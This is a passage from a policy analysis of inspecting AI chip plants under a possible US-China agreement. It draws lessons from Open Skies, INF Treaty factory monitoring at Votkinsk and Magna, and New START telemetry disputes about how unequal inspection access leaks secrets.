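| Makers and serial numbers of machines | Only to estimate capacity | To cut off spare parts and repairs |

China has already lost one secret this way, when TechInsights found a TSMC die in a single chip and the public learned that Huawei had a supply of them. Inspectors who took samples at a packaging plant could make similar discoveries every month. In late 2026 outsiders still did not know who made the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's newest chips. An inspector might find out by looking at one, and if the memory was smuggled, the companies involved could face American sanctions.

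Some inspection plans would require countries to disclose this information. Under Baker's plan, each country would declare its chipmaking machines as well as its chips. China would therefore have to give the United States a list of the foreign equipment its industry depends on.

The United States could use such information without starting a war or even leaving the agreement. It already restricts exports to Chinese chipmakers, so officials would only have to add names to existing lists. This makes exploiting inspections more tempting than exploiting many of the military secrets in Coe and Vaynman's cases was. China could retaliate with its own export controls if its inspectors found American suppliers that relied on Chinese materials.

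In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office accused "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting peaceful technology in the name of nonproliferation. This is a complaint about export controls in general, not a policy on inspecting chip plants. Huawei executives have admitted that the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand, but they have not said exactly which parts are scarce or who supplies them. Inspectors might be able to find out.

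The risk varies between plants. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. For any technology that states want to limit, they ask how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the rest of the economy and the armed forces use it. Inspectors will see more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to distinguish and have few other uses. Biotechnology is widely used, and its military uses are hard to distinguish because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

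A fab resembles the fermenter in some ways. The building is easy to find, but SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors on the same lines as its AI chips, and inspectors would have to look at both to tell them apart. China would reveal less by opening a packaging plant that handled mainly AI chips, although inspectors would still see the memory there. They could also count the AI chips more accurately at such a plant.

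China may have less to hide in future. As Huawei replaces foreign parts with Chinese ones, inspections will expose fewer suppliers to sanctions and so become less dangerous to China. Outside estimates will also become less accurate, so the United States will want inspections more.

### Whether disclosure could help China

Secrecy can backfire if it leads rivals to overestimate a country's strength. In the Carnegie chapter, Wu wrote that China's silence had led some foreign scholars to believe wrongly that it had many more warheads than most experts thought, and so to oppose cuts in their own countries' arsenals. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) also finds that uncertainty about China's growing arsenal has led to worst-case assumptions. For example, if only a third of China's new silos hold missiles, an analyst who assumed that they were all full would count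 three times as many missiles as they actually hold.

American strategists are debating whether the United States needs more warheads to deter China and Russia together. If China has fewer warheads than they fear, publishing its true count might make China safer.

Coe and Vaynman leave this possibility out of their model. They assume that a state would already have revealed anything to its advantage, with or without inspections. By that reasoning, China's silence suggests that its leaders expect the truth to hurt them. But the assumption holds only if others would believe the disclosure. If Beijing announced that it had 600 warheads, Washington might well suspect it of hiding another 400. Inspections could make a reassuring number believable.

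But Chinese leaders may not want to reassure anyone. According to Semafor, Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy, thinks the recent build-up came largely from a belief that the United States was more assertive because it saw China as weak. A government that believes this would rather have its rivals overestimate its arsenal.

A high estimate of its chip capacity may even have benefited China. American officials reportedly considered estimates that Huawei could make a few million 910Cs. If they had known its capacity was far lower, they would have had one less reason to allow Nvidia's H200 sales. China would therefore have reason to fear an accurate count that showed its industry was weak, at least while it still wanted to buy American chips.

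High estimates could also hurt China by encouraging Americans to build data centres faster or to reject any limit on their own chips. Whether disclosure would help depends on which of these reactions Beijing expects, and the nuclear record suggests that it worries more about appearing weak.

### How better analysis makes disclosure costlier

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to make agreements easier, because a state that can see more from outside needs fewer inspections. Daley argues that better analysis also creates a risk, because the tools that detect cheating can extract secrets from information that looks harmless when a country hands it over.

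Daley's example is an agreement to declare large AI training runs, but the argument applies to chip plants too. In the earlier worked example, SMIC used 54,000 wafers to make 4.32 million dies, which became 311,000 finished chips. Suppose China disclosed only the last number. An American analyst who had learned the number of wafers from another source, and assumed that a fifth of the packages failed, could work backwards:

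311,000 chips × 2 dies ÷ 0.8 ÷ 4.32 million dies = 18% die yield

A count of chips alone would then have revealed one of SMIC's most sensitive numbers. A few years earlier, when analysts had only a rough guess at the number of wafers, the same count would have revealed much less. Analysts can also store old disclosures and reexamine them with better tools, so China would have to consider what Americans might infer in ten years.

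According to Daley, this fear could set off a vicious circle. The inspected country restricts what it shares, which leaves the other side less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home point to the uncertainty and demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the inspected country more worried about spying.

Something similar happened in the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. American opponents of a ban stressed that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley argues that both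 numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not scientific results.

Daley bases the circle on history and does not measure how strong it would be for AI. The circle could also weaken over time. If American analysts could work out SMIC's yield without China's help, inspections would no longer give that secret away. Li Bin made a similar point about nuclear weapons, arguing that commercial satellite images had made some kinds of concealment pointless.

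Daley mainly proposes designing inspections to show whether the host is complying while revealing as little else as possible. The host should also be able to check what the inspectors recorded and kept. At a packaging plant, inspectors might count sealed boxes at the exit without entering the building. But they would have to open some of the boxes to confirm that the declared chips were inside, and anyone who examined those chips closely enough might learn who had made the memory.

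## Open Skies and the equal right to overfly

American and Russian leaders have twice considered an equal right to photograph each other's territory from the air. President Dwight Eisenhower offered it to the Soviet Union in 1955, but the Soviet leaders refused. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, allowed such flights over North America, Europe and Russia, but the United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. In both cases the country with poorer information of its own stood to gain more, which was the United States in 1955 and probably Russia under the treaty.

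### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

On 21 July 1955, at a summit with the Soviet, British and French leaders, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose. *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990) describes the detailed plan that American diplomats submitted to a United Nations committee in August. Each country would fly its own planes as often as it liked, with a representative of the host on board. The blueprints would list military units and factories with their locations, and observers on the ground would check them. Both sides would hand over similar kinds of information at the same time, so that neither could collect the other's secrets and then stop.

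The rights were equal, but American knowledge of Soviet forces was poor. In 1955 observers at a Soviet air show reported more than 30 of the new Bison bombers. According to a CIA history of the U-2 spy plane (1992), they had seen the same 10 aircraft several times, as the planes circled out of sight and flew past again. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later acknowledged in a CIA statement that the United States had lacked adequate knowledge of Soviet missiles, bombers and nuclear weapons production in 1955 and 1956. The Intelligence Advisory Committee, made up of the heads of the American intelligence services, considered aerial photography the most feasible additional way to fill the gaps.

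There is less evidence about what Moscow knew, but Americans discussed their own forces in public. In early 1956 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, told a Senate committee that the Soviet Union had more Bison bombers than the United States had B-52s, and the magazine *Aviation Week* reported the warning. Soviet analysts could read American magazines, but American analysts had no comparable Soviet press.

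The earlier formula for information gain can roughly estimate the effect of this difference. Suppose the United States knew the number of Soviet bombers only to within a factor of three, the Soviet Union knew the American number to within 20%, and aerial photographs would let either side count the other's bombers to within 10%. The United States would gain ½ × log₂ 134 = 3.5 bits and the Soviet Union ½ × log₂ 4.7 = 1.1 bits. The 20% is a guess, but the Soviet Union would gain more than the United States only if its starting error were larger than a factor of three.

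### What Washington wanted from the flights

The CIA file titled *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955) also contains American planning papers from August and September 1955. The inspections were mainly meant to warn of a surprise attack, so a draft list of targets began with the bases from which Soviet bombers could reach the United States. It also included missile launch sites, nuclear weapons stores, and the factories that made bombers, missiles and nuclear weapons.

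Officials hoped to learn about more than preparations for an attack. Their September report said inspections could eventually cover "essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". Eight task forces were designing the system, including one on steel and another on budgets and finance. In August the planners had proposed assessing how much inspections would add to what American intelligence already had. The September report postponed a full assessment until the inspection plan was ready.

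According to Coe and Vaynman, a 1951 CIA report examined whether the United States or the Soviet Union would benefit more from the incidental information that inspectors picked up. It recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though only inspections could assure Washington that the Soviet Union was complying.

Washington could also benefit if Moscow refused. The idea had reached Eisenhower through a panel of experts that met at Quantico, Virginia. The panel believed America's military lead could shrink over the next five years, and wanted to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. If Moscow was not serious, Boulden explains, the United States could start a large spending programme to keep its lead. Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, described the panel's papers as a list of tactical moves. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of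 state, eventually supported the offer because it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States.

It is less clear whether Eisenhower himself expected a refusal. According to the CIA's history, he hoped the Soviet Union would accept but said beforehand that "if they don't accept it, we'll fly the U-2", which was already in development. The History.com article *Eisenhower presents his open skies plan* quotes him as saying later that he had known Moscow would refuse, but that may be hindsight. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records him telling the Council a week after the summit that the United States should keep pressing the offer, even if it had to accept some Soviet inspection proposals in return.

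### Whether Khrushchev's objection was sound

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, rejected the offer over refreshments on the day Eisenhower made it. According to the American record of the conversation, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955), Khrushchev said the flights would do nothing for disarmament and would only help both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they had. Eisenhower later recalled that Khrushchev had called the idea an espionage plot.

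Khrushchev had good reason to refuse on the information alone, because the Soviet Union would have given up more secrets than it gained, and American planners did want much more than a warning of attack. But "confirm" understated what the flights could do. American estimates of Soviet bombers were badly wrong, and photographs would have corrected them by showing that the force was smaller than Americans feared. That might have weakened the case for building more American bombers, though it would also have exposed Soviet weakness.

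Rejecting Open Skies did not keep Soviet territory hidden either. On 4 and 5 July 1956, U-2s photographed Leningrad's shipyards, Moscow and the factory that built the Bison bomber. American planes were now flying over the Soviet Union, which had no right to send its own over the United States. The refusal still kept a good deal secret, because Eisenhower at first authorised only ten days of U-2 flights. Under his Geneva offer, the Americans could have flown without limit and compared their photographs with Soviet blueprints.

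Khrushchev also complained that the offer would leave weapons at their existing levels. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that in May, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, had proposed inspections together with a levelling-off in the development of bombers and missiles. At Geneva, Eisenhower offered the inspections without the limits. That autumn, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said his government might accept aerial photography, but only in the last stage of an agreement to reduce armaments and eliminate atomic weapons.

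The Soviet Union also objected that the offer left out American forces in other countries, and its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that flights should cover their bases too. This was also a reasonable complaint about information, because the United States kept aircraft abroad that Soviet flights over American soil would never photograph. China could make the same objection to a chip agreement that left out Taiwan.

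Some Americans thought the Soviet Union would gain more. The *Chicago Tribune*, quoted in *Ike's Proposal*, Time's collection of press reactions, warned that the plan would give Soviet planners "precisely the information they most need" for a surprise attack. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during supposedly peaceful flights. Dulles replied that the inspections might need relatively few planes. The *Tribune*'s worry was more serious, because even a small correction to the known position of a bomber base could help an attacker, although it would add very few bits of information.

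Giving each side the same area to inspect did not solve the problem. In April 1957 the Soviet Union offered to open a strip along its western border and all its territory east of about Lake Baikal. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) judged the western strip almost worthless for warning of an attack. The eastern zone was more useful because it was closest to the United States, but few long-range bombers were permanently based there and the Soviet Union could move them in or out quickly. Dulles agreed with the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the zones Stassen had proposed heavily favoured the Soviet Union in military and industrial importance, according to a National Security Council record published by ICAAD.

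### How the 1992 treaty worked

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The NATO countries and the former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. It eventually had 34 members.

Unlike Eisenhower's offer, the treaty limited the number of flights. Each member had a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year, and an active quota, the number it could make over other members. The active quota could not exceed the passive one. The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Britain, France and Germany each had 12.

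Equal quotas gave unequal coverage. Russia and Belarus together have about 17.3 million square kilometres of territory and the United States about 9.8 million, so 42 flights of the same length over each would cover the United States nearly 1.8 times as densely. In practice, Russia had to divide its flights among many countries. By 2016 the United States had flown over Russia 196 times, while Russia had flown over the United States 71 times.

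A visiting crew gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and then submitted a flight plan. The host could ask for changes for flight safety but could not close an area simply because it contained military secrets. The host's officers flew with the visitors, and the host could insist on supplying the plane.

The treaty allowed ordinary cameras to take images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, about enough to tell a tank from a truck. Host countries could inspect the cameras to check that they were no sharper. Any member could buy copies of the images from any flight, even one it had not taken part in.

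### Why American critics thought Russia gained more

By the time the treaty took effect, American satellites could take sharper pictures than the treaty allowed from aircraft, and could do so without notice. Russia's spy satellites were fewer and less capable, so Russia could learn more from a flight over the United States than the United States could from a flight over Russia.

American military leaders made this complaint to Congress in 2016, when Russia was seeking approval for new digital cameras. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified to a House subcommittee that the flights gave Russia valuable intelligence on American infrastructure, bases and ports. He thought this was a significant advantage and wanted to deny it to Russia. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded America's nuclear forces, wrote to the subcommittee's chairman that the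 treaty had become a critical part of Russian intelligence collection against the United States.

Supporters of the treaty replied that Russia could already get similar pictures from its own satellites and from commercial ones. American officers were on board every Russian flight over the United States, and the notice period gave bases time to cover sensitive equipment. The United States also received copies of the images, so it knew what Russia had photographed. In 2018 Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, wrote to Congress that remaining in the treaty was in America's interest.

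Both sides of this argument may have been right. Russia probably gained more from the images than the United States did, but neither may have gained much, because the same pictures were increasingly available commercially. Stewart and Haney described the benefit to Russia but published no measurement of how much the flights added to what it learned from other sources.

### What image sharing did for the allies

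Most European members had no spy satellites. The treaty let them photograph Russian forces or buy other members' pictures instead of relying on what Washington chose to show them. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels, the United States made a special flight over Ukraine with observers from several allied countries. Every treaty member could see the pictures from that flight. American satellites could have watched the same area, but governments usually keep their best satellite pictures secret.

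Many countries could use each Open Skies picture of Russia, and some of them knew far less about Russian forces than Washington did. The United States learned little from the pictures, but they made it easier to persuade allies of what it already knew. Sharing them therefore changed the balance between Russia and the Western alliance, though not between Russian and American intelligence. American critics who compared only Russia and the United States left this benefit out.

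The allies had mattered much less to the 1955 offer, under which only the United States and the Soviet Union would have conducted flights. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles reported from Geneva that the offer had surprised the British and French. By 2020 the treaty's most prominent foreign defenders were European governments. When the United States announced its withdrawal, France, Germany and several others issued a joint statement expressing regret and calling the treaty useful.

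### The two withdrawals

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and left in November. The administration's main stated reason was that Russia was breaking the treaty. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, and had kept planes away from its border with the breakaway regions of Georgia. It had also refused a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. The allies shared some of these complaints but wanted to resolve them within the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also accused Russia of using the images to plan attacks on infrastructure, a complaint similar to the one Stewart had made four years earlier.

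Russia had tolerated image sharing while it could fly over the United States in return. After the United States withdrew, Russia lost that access, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their images on to the United States. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to do so, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

In *No Losers*, Perkovich lists the treaty among agreements that made relations between Russia and the West more predictable. The treaty's record suggests that unequal gains do not quickly destroy an agreement. The United States had better satellites throughout its membership but stayed for almost 19 years after the treaty took effect. The gap gave American critics an argument for leaving, and Russian violations made that argument more persuasive.

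### How far the comparison applies to chip plants

The United States took opposite sides in the two disputes. It proposed the flights when it knew little about Soviet forces, and its generals complained about the flights once it had excellent satellites. That supports the idea that American inspectors would gain more than Chinese ones from equal access to chip plants today, since the United States has poorer public information about the other country's output. It also suggests that China could become the one to gain more if its output became easier to estimate from outside, or if American output became harder to estimate.

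Sharing findings with other governments would also work differently than under Open Skies. European and Asian governments might value an official count of both countries' chips, much as the allies valued photographs of Russia. But if inspectors shared what they saw inside a Chinese plant, more potential rivals would learn about China's suppliers and production problems. Sharing only an agreed total could give other governments most of the benefit while revealing less about China's plants.

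The comparison with Open Skies is weakest on what aerial photographs can show. Bombers often stand in the open, where an analyst can count them. A photograph of a chip plant shows the building and perhaps the trucks outside, but not how many wafers are inside, which designs are on them or how many dies fail. Photographs could help analysts estimate SMIC's total capacity, but they couldn't show the share of wafers used for AI chips, which matters far more to Huawei's output.

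American satellites eventually supplied much of what Eisenhower had wanted from aircraft, so Washington had less need for Soviet permission. But satellites cannot count chips. To learn what share of a plant's output is AI chips, or what the failure rate is, the United States would still need production records, sources inside the industry or inspectors on the factory floor, and China would have more to lose from those than from a plane passing overhead.

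## Inspectors at American and Soviet missile factories

From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept up to 30 inspectors day and night outside one of the other's missile factories. This is the closest precedent for permanent monitoring of chip plants. The two teams had equal rights, but the Americans watched a factory that was still assembling nuclear missiles, while the Soviet team watched one that had stopped making the banned kind a year earlier. The Americans probably learned more, and by 2009 Russia no longer wanted to host them.

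The inspectors were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

### Washington's retreat in 1987

Satellites could count missile silos, but the missiles under discussion were on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, American negotiators therefore demanded almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles, "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe at home, because it was confident that Moscow would reject them and give Washington the moral high ground.

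In 1984, when officials were debating inspections for a ban on chemical weapons, the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed making any proposal that the United States could not itself accept.

Soviet leaders then changed their position. In August 1986 the head of the Soviet General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned the Politburo, the country's top political committee, that inspections in Europe would expose how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that the military was mostly hiding its incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but would hardly affect the balance of power. In April 1987 Gorbachev proposed very intrusive inspections to the American secretary of state, George Shultz. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the American plan would send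 inspectors only to a factory's gates, while the Soviet plan would let them inside.

Washington had started to work on narrower inspections in 1986, so the Soviet offer was not the only reason for its retreat. But the offer made American agencies worry more that Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes that contractors used to make weapons. The CIA recommended doing without on-site inspections. Critics called Washington's old demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into places as irrelevant as the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

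Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that monitoring strict enough to almost certainly detect Soviet cheating might also have given Soviet inspectors critical information about American defences. Less than a month before the INF Treaty was signed, the two governments had agreed on what to ban but were still arguing about inspections, including which American sites to exclude. They settled on inspections of listed sites, plus permanent monitors at one factory in each country. Coe and Vaynman read this compromise as making inspections safe enough for both sides.

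China could test an American offer in the same way, by accepting it. Washington would be in a stronger position if it had already asked Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers what Chinese inspectors could learn at their plants and whether the companies would let them in.

### Two unequal factories

Article XI of the treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) let each side monitor a plant where the other assembled missiles with a stage that looked like part of a banned missile. The Soviet Union had such a plant at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. Workers there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and were still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars.

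The United States had no plant of this kind, so the treaty provided for a substitute, a factory that had once made banned missiles. The two sides agreed on Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile until June 1987. The purpose was reciprocity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history. Another chapter, *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, notes that Magna was the only American defence plant where Soviet inspectors were ever permanently stationed.

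The Soviet Union could keep building the SS-25 at the same factory, which was more valuable to it than access to Magna. Washington would probably not have accepted this if the missiles had left in sealed canisters with nobody checking them.

The treaty allowed monitoring for up to 13 years. From the third year, however, both countries would lose the right to monitor a factory if neither assembled such a missile for 12 months in a row, unless production resumed. Only the Soviet Union was assembling one, so its production schedule determined whether inspectors could stay at either plant.

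### Checking what came out

The inspectors could not enter either factory. All large shipments had to leave through one gate, and there could be no more than two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. They could also patrol the perimeter, a 4.7-kilometre walk at Votkinsk. The treaty's inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what happened at the gate:

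1. The host announced any shipment big and heavy enough to contain a banned missile or its longest stage before it reached the gate.
2. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle coming out. If it was too small or too light to carry such a missile or stage, they let it go.
3. If a vehicle was large enough but the host said it contained no missile, the host had to prove this.
4. If the host said it did contain a missile, inspectors could measure the canister from outside and scan its contents. Eight times a year, they could also look inside an open canister.

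At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet inspectors at first relied on their eyes, a tape measure and a measuring rod, because their electronic equipment took more than a year to arrive and start working. They were looking for anything at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

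Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. Military officers and civilian officials led the team and dealt with the Soviet authorities. Each country paid for its own inspectors' housing. The Soviet inspectors' housing in Utah was a $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and tennis court.

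Managers at Magna treated the inspectors as a security risk. All employees and senior managers received training on the treaty and on security precautions, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American escorts accompanied the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", as the US inspection agency's director put it.

Inspectors at a chip plant would have a harder job because chips are small. A missile stage more than three metres long cannot leave a factory in an ordinary car, so inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna could ignore most of the traffic. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors at a packaging plant would have to search people as well as vehicles, or accept that a few chips might get past them and concentrate on large shipments.

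### The X-ray scanner

The two Soviet missiles were easiest to tell apart by their second stages, which were 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The Americans brought an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage through a closed canister. It was designed to show whether a missile was of the banned type while revealing as little as possible about the permitted ones.

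Opening eight canisters a year was a much weaker check than using a scanner, which could check every missile leaving the factory. Suppose 80 missiles left in a year and one was a disguised SS-20. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 67%.

The Americans did not finish installing CargoScan until January 1990, 18 months after they began monitoring the plant. Soviet officials then raised objections about X-ray safety, operating procedures and how the Americans would store the recordings. On 1 March, when a missile left the factory by rail, they refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days under constant watch.

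On 9 March the Soviet officials announced that they were taking a missile away from the factory. They let the Americans look inside its canister, but sent out two more missiles the same day without allowing scans. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the procedures. The scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

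Soviet officials later complained that CargoScan's images covered several centimetres more than the rules allowed. Even a slightly larger image could show part of a missile that inspectors had no need to see, and the Soviet government was willing to reveal only the length of one stage.

A scanner at a packaging plant could perhaps distinguish AI chips from phone processors by their size and stacked memory, without showing who made the memory. China would have to be satisfied that the scanner recorded nothing more. The experience at Votkinsk suggests that the two countries could take many months to agree on the details after inspectors arrived.

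### What each side could learn

At the end of each month, the inspectors reported how many vehicles carrying large missiles or stages had left the factory. At Votkinsk, this gave the United States a running count of the SS-25s leaving the plant, although the INF Treaty did not limit that missile. The reports were evidence that SS-20 production had not resumed, and they were probably also valuable to American intelligence because mobile missiles were hard to count by satellite.

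Soviet inspectors at Magna could count large rocket stages in the same way. But Magna made motors, not finished missiles, and American defence budgets already showed how many missiles the armed forces were buying. The inspectors could mainly confirm that the plant had not resumed making Pershing II motors. The treaty entitled them to install their own X-ray scanner, but they chose not to, perhaps because they expected little benefit.

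Chinese inspectors at TSMC's Arizona plant could be in a similar position, seeing dies leave for packaging in Taiwan while American inspectors at a Huawei packaging plant count finished chips.

### Equal quotas and unequal totals

The INF Treaty also provided for ordinary visits to missile bases, storage depots and other sites. The Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, including sites in allied countries. Each side could make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. That was enough for the Americans to visit each Soviet site about 1.4 times and for the Soviets to visit each American site about six times.

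Other inspections depended on how much there was to check. At the start, each side could visit every declared site except missile factories to confirm what was there, in what the treaty's officials called baseline inspections. Inspectors also watched the destruction of missiles and made closeout inspections when sites shut down. The Soviet Union had more sites and destroyed 1,846 missiles, against 846 for the United States, so it received more of these visits. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the totals up to June of that year:

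| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles and equipment | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Factory monitoring | 290 | 279 |
| Total | 749 | 554 |

Excluding factory monitoring, which was continuous and so hard to count as separate inspections, the totals were 459 and 275. Baseline and closeout visits account for 85% of the difference.

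Official sources disagree about the final totals. In May 2001 the American representative, Stephen Steiner, said the United States had made 540 inspections and the other side 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), released five days earlier, gave 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. But 540 plus 311 is 851, so the fact sheet seems to list the joint total as the American one and the American total as the Soviet one. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, repeated the figures of 851 and 540 and added them to get 1,391.

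A Russian general gave a third pair of numbers, 770 American inspections and 440 Russian ones, in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001). These totals may include some of the factory monitoring. Their ratio, about 1.75 to 1, is almost the same as Steiner's.

Steiner's figures fit the 1994 table best. Each side had 80 short-notice visits left after June 1994. From then until 2001, the American total rose by 81, and the total for Russia and the other successor states rose by 36. If the two sources counted the same way, the United States used essentially its whole quota, while the other side used less than half. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and it may also have thought it would learn little from more visits to American sites.

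A chip agreement could combine the two kinds of inspection. Inspectors would first visit every declared plant once, and then each side would have an equal quota of short-notice visits. If China had more plants, it would have to accept more initial visits, but the United States would at least have seen all the declared plants.

### How monitoring at Votkinsk ended

START, the 1991 treaty in which the two countries agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear forces, also included factory monitoring. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* calls it "perimeter and portal continuous monitoring", and Baker later used much the same term for permanently monitoring a chip plant's exits. Because START limited long-range mobile missiles, the number of SS-25s leaving Votkinsk now mattered for checking compliance.

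According to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START when INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but Magna had no START monitoring. START had given Moscow the right to monitor another Utah plant, at Promontory, which had made parts of the American Peacekeeper missile. But by 2009, Russia had no permanent monitors at any American factory.

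Russian officials complained that the arrangement had become one-sided. Votkinsk was making Russia's newest missiles, and American inspectors could count every one that left. The United States was not building mobile missiles, so Russia had no equivalent factory to watch. American officials could reply that the rules were the same for both countries and that Russia was the one building missiles that were hard to count. Both points were true, but the American reply gave Russia no reason to renew the arrangement.

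START was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and the two governments were negotiating a replacement, New START. *Cable 09STATE91106*, a 2009 American diplomatic message leaked to WikiLeaks, contains draft inspection rules that still mention continuous monitoring, so at least one side had not yet given up on it. The American inspectors left Votkinsk when START expired, and New START, signed in April 2010, did not provide for their return.

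Instead, each country had to give the other 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Each missile also had a unique identification number, which inspectors could check during visits to bases. The Americans could no longer confirm for themselves that no other missiles were leaving Votkinsk, but if they later found a missile with an undeclared number, they would know something was wrong.

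Chip inspectors could use serial numbers in the same way, by comparing a packaging plant's declarations with the chips they found in data centres. This would be less intrusive than guarding the plant's gates, but it would not reveal chips that went straight from the factory to a secret store. The system that replaced monitoring at Votkinsk has the same weakness.

Russia complained about unequal access again in August 2022, when it suspended New START inspections. It accused the United States of demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones, according to Ritter (2022), a former inspector at Votkinsk and a critic of American policy. Russia said Western sanctions made it hard for its inspectors to get visas and flights. Chinese inspectors would also need American visas, so a chip agreement would have to guarantee travel as well as entry to the plants.

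### Missile test data and Putin's demand

The New START negotiators also disagreed about telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to engineers during a test flight. START had banned both countries from encrypting most of these signals and required them to hand over recordings of their tests.

Telemetry helped each side check START's limits. One of these, according to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, was on the total throw-weight of each country's deployed missiles, which is roughly the load they can carry. An analyst who knew an engine's thrust could work out the mass it was pushing:

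mass = thrust ÷ acceleration

For example, if the last stage produced 100,000 newtons of thrust and its instruments recorded an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared just before the fuel ran out, the remaining mass was 2,500 kilograms. If the empty stage weighed 1,000 kilograms, the missile was carrying 1,500 kilograms. Test data could also show whether a missile had released more warheads than the number START assigned to it.

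By 2009 Russia was testing new missiles, including the land-based RS-24 and the submarine-launched Bulava. The United States was mainly testing the Minuteman III and Trident II, in service since 1970 and 1990 respectively. Russia already had years of data on both American missiles and would learn little from another recording, while American analysts could learn a great deal from a recording of an RS-24 test.

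The formula used earlier for chip counts gives a rough estimate of the difference. Suppose a recording lets an analyst estimate a missile's load to within 5%. If a Russian analyst already knew the load to within 5%, as might be the case for a Minuteman III, the recording adds 0.5 bits. If an American analyst knew the load of a new Russian missile only to within a factor of 1.5, it adds 3.1 bits. A one-for-one exchange of recordings would therefore have strongly favoured Washington.

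Russia could also point out that the new treaty's rules made telemetry less necessary for checking compliance. New START would not limit throw-weight, and it would count the warheads actually on each missile instead of assigning a number to each missile type. American officials still wanted telemetry to help them understand Russia's new weapons.

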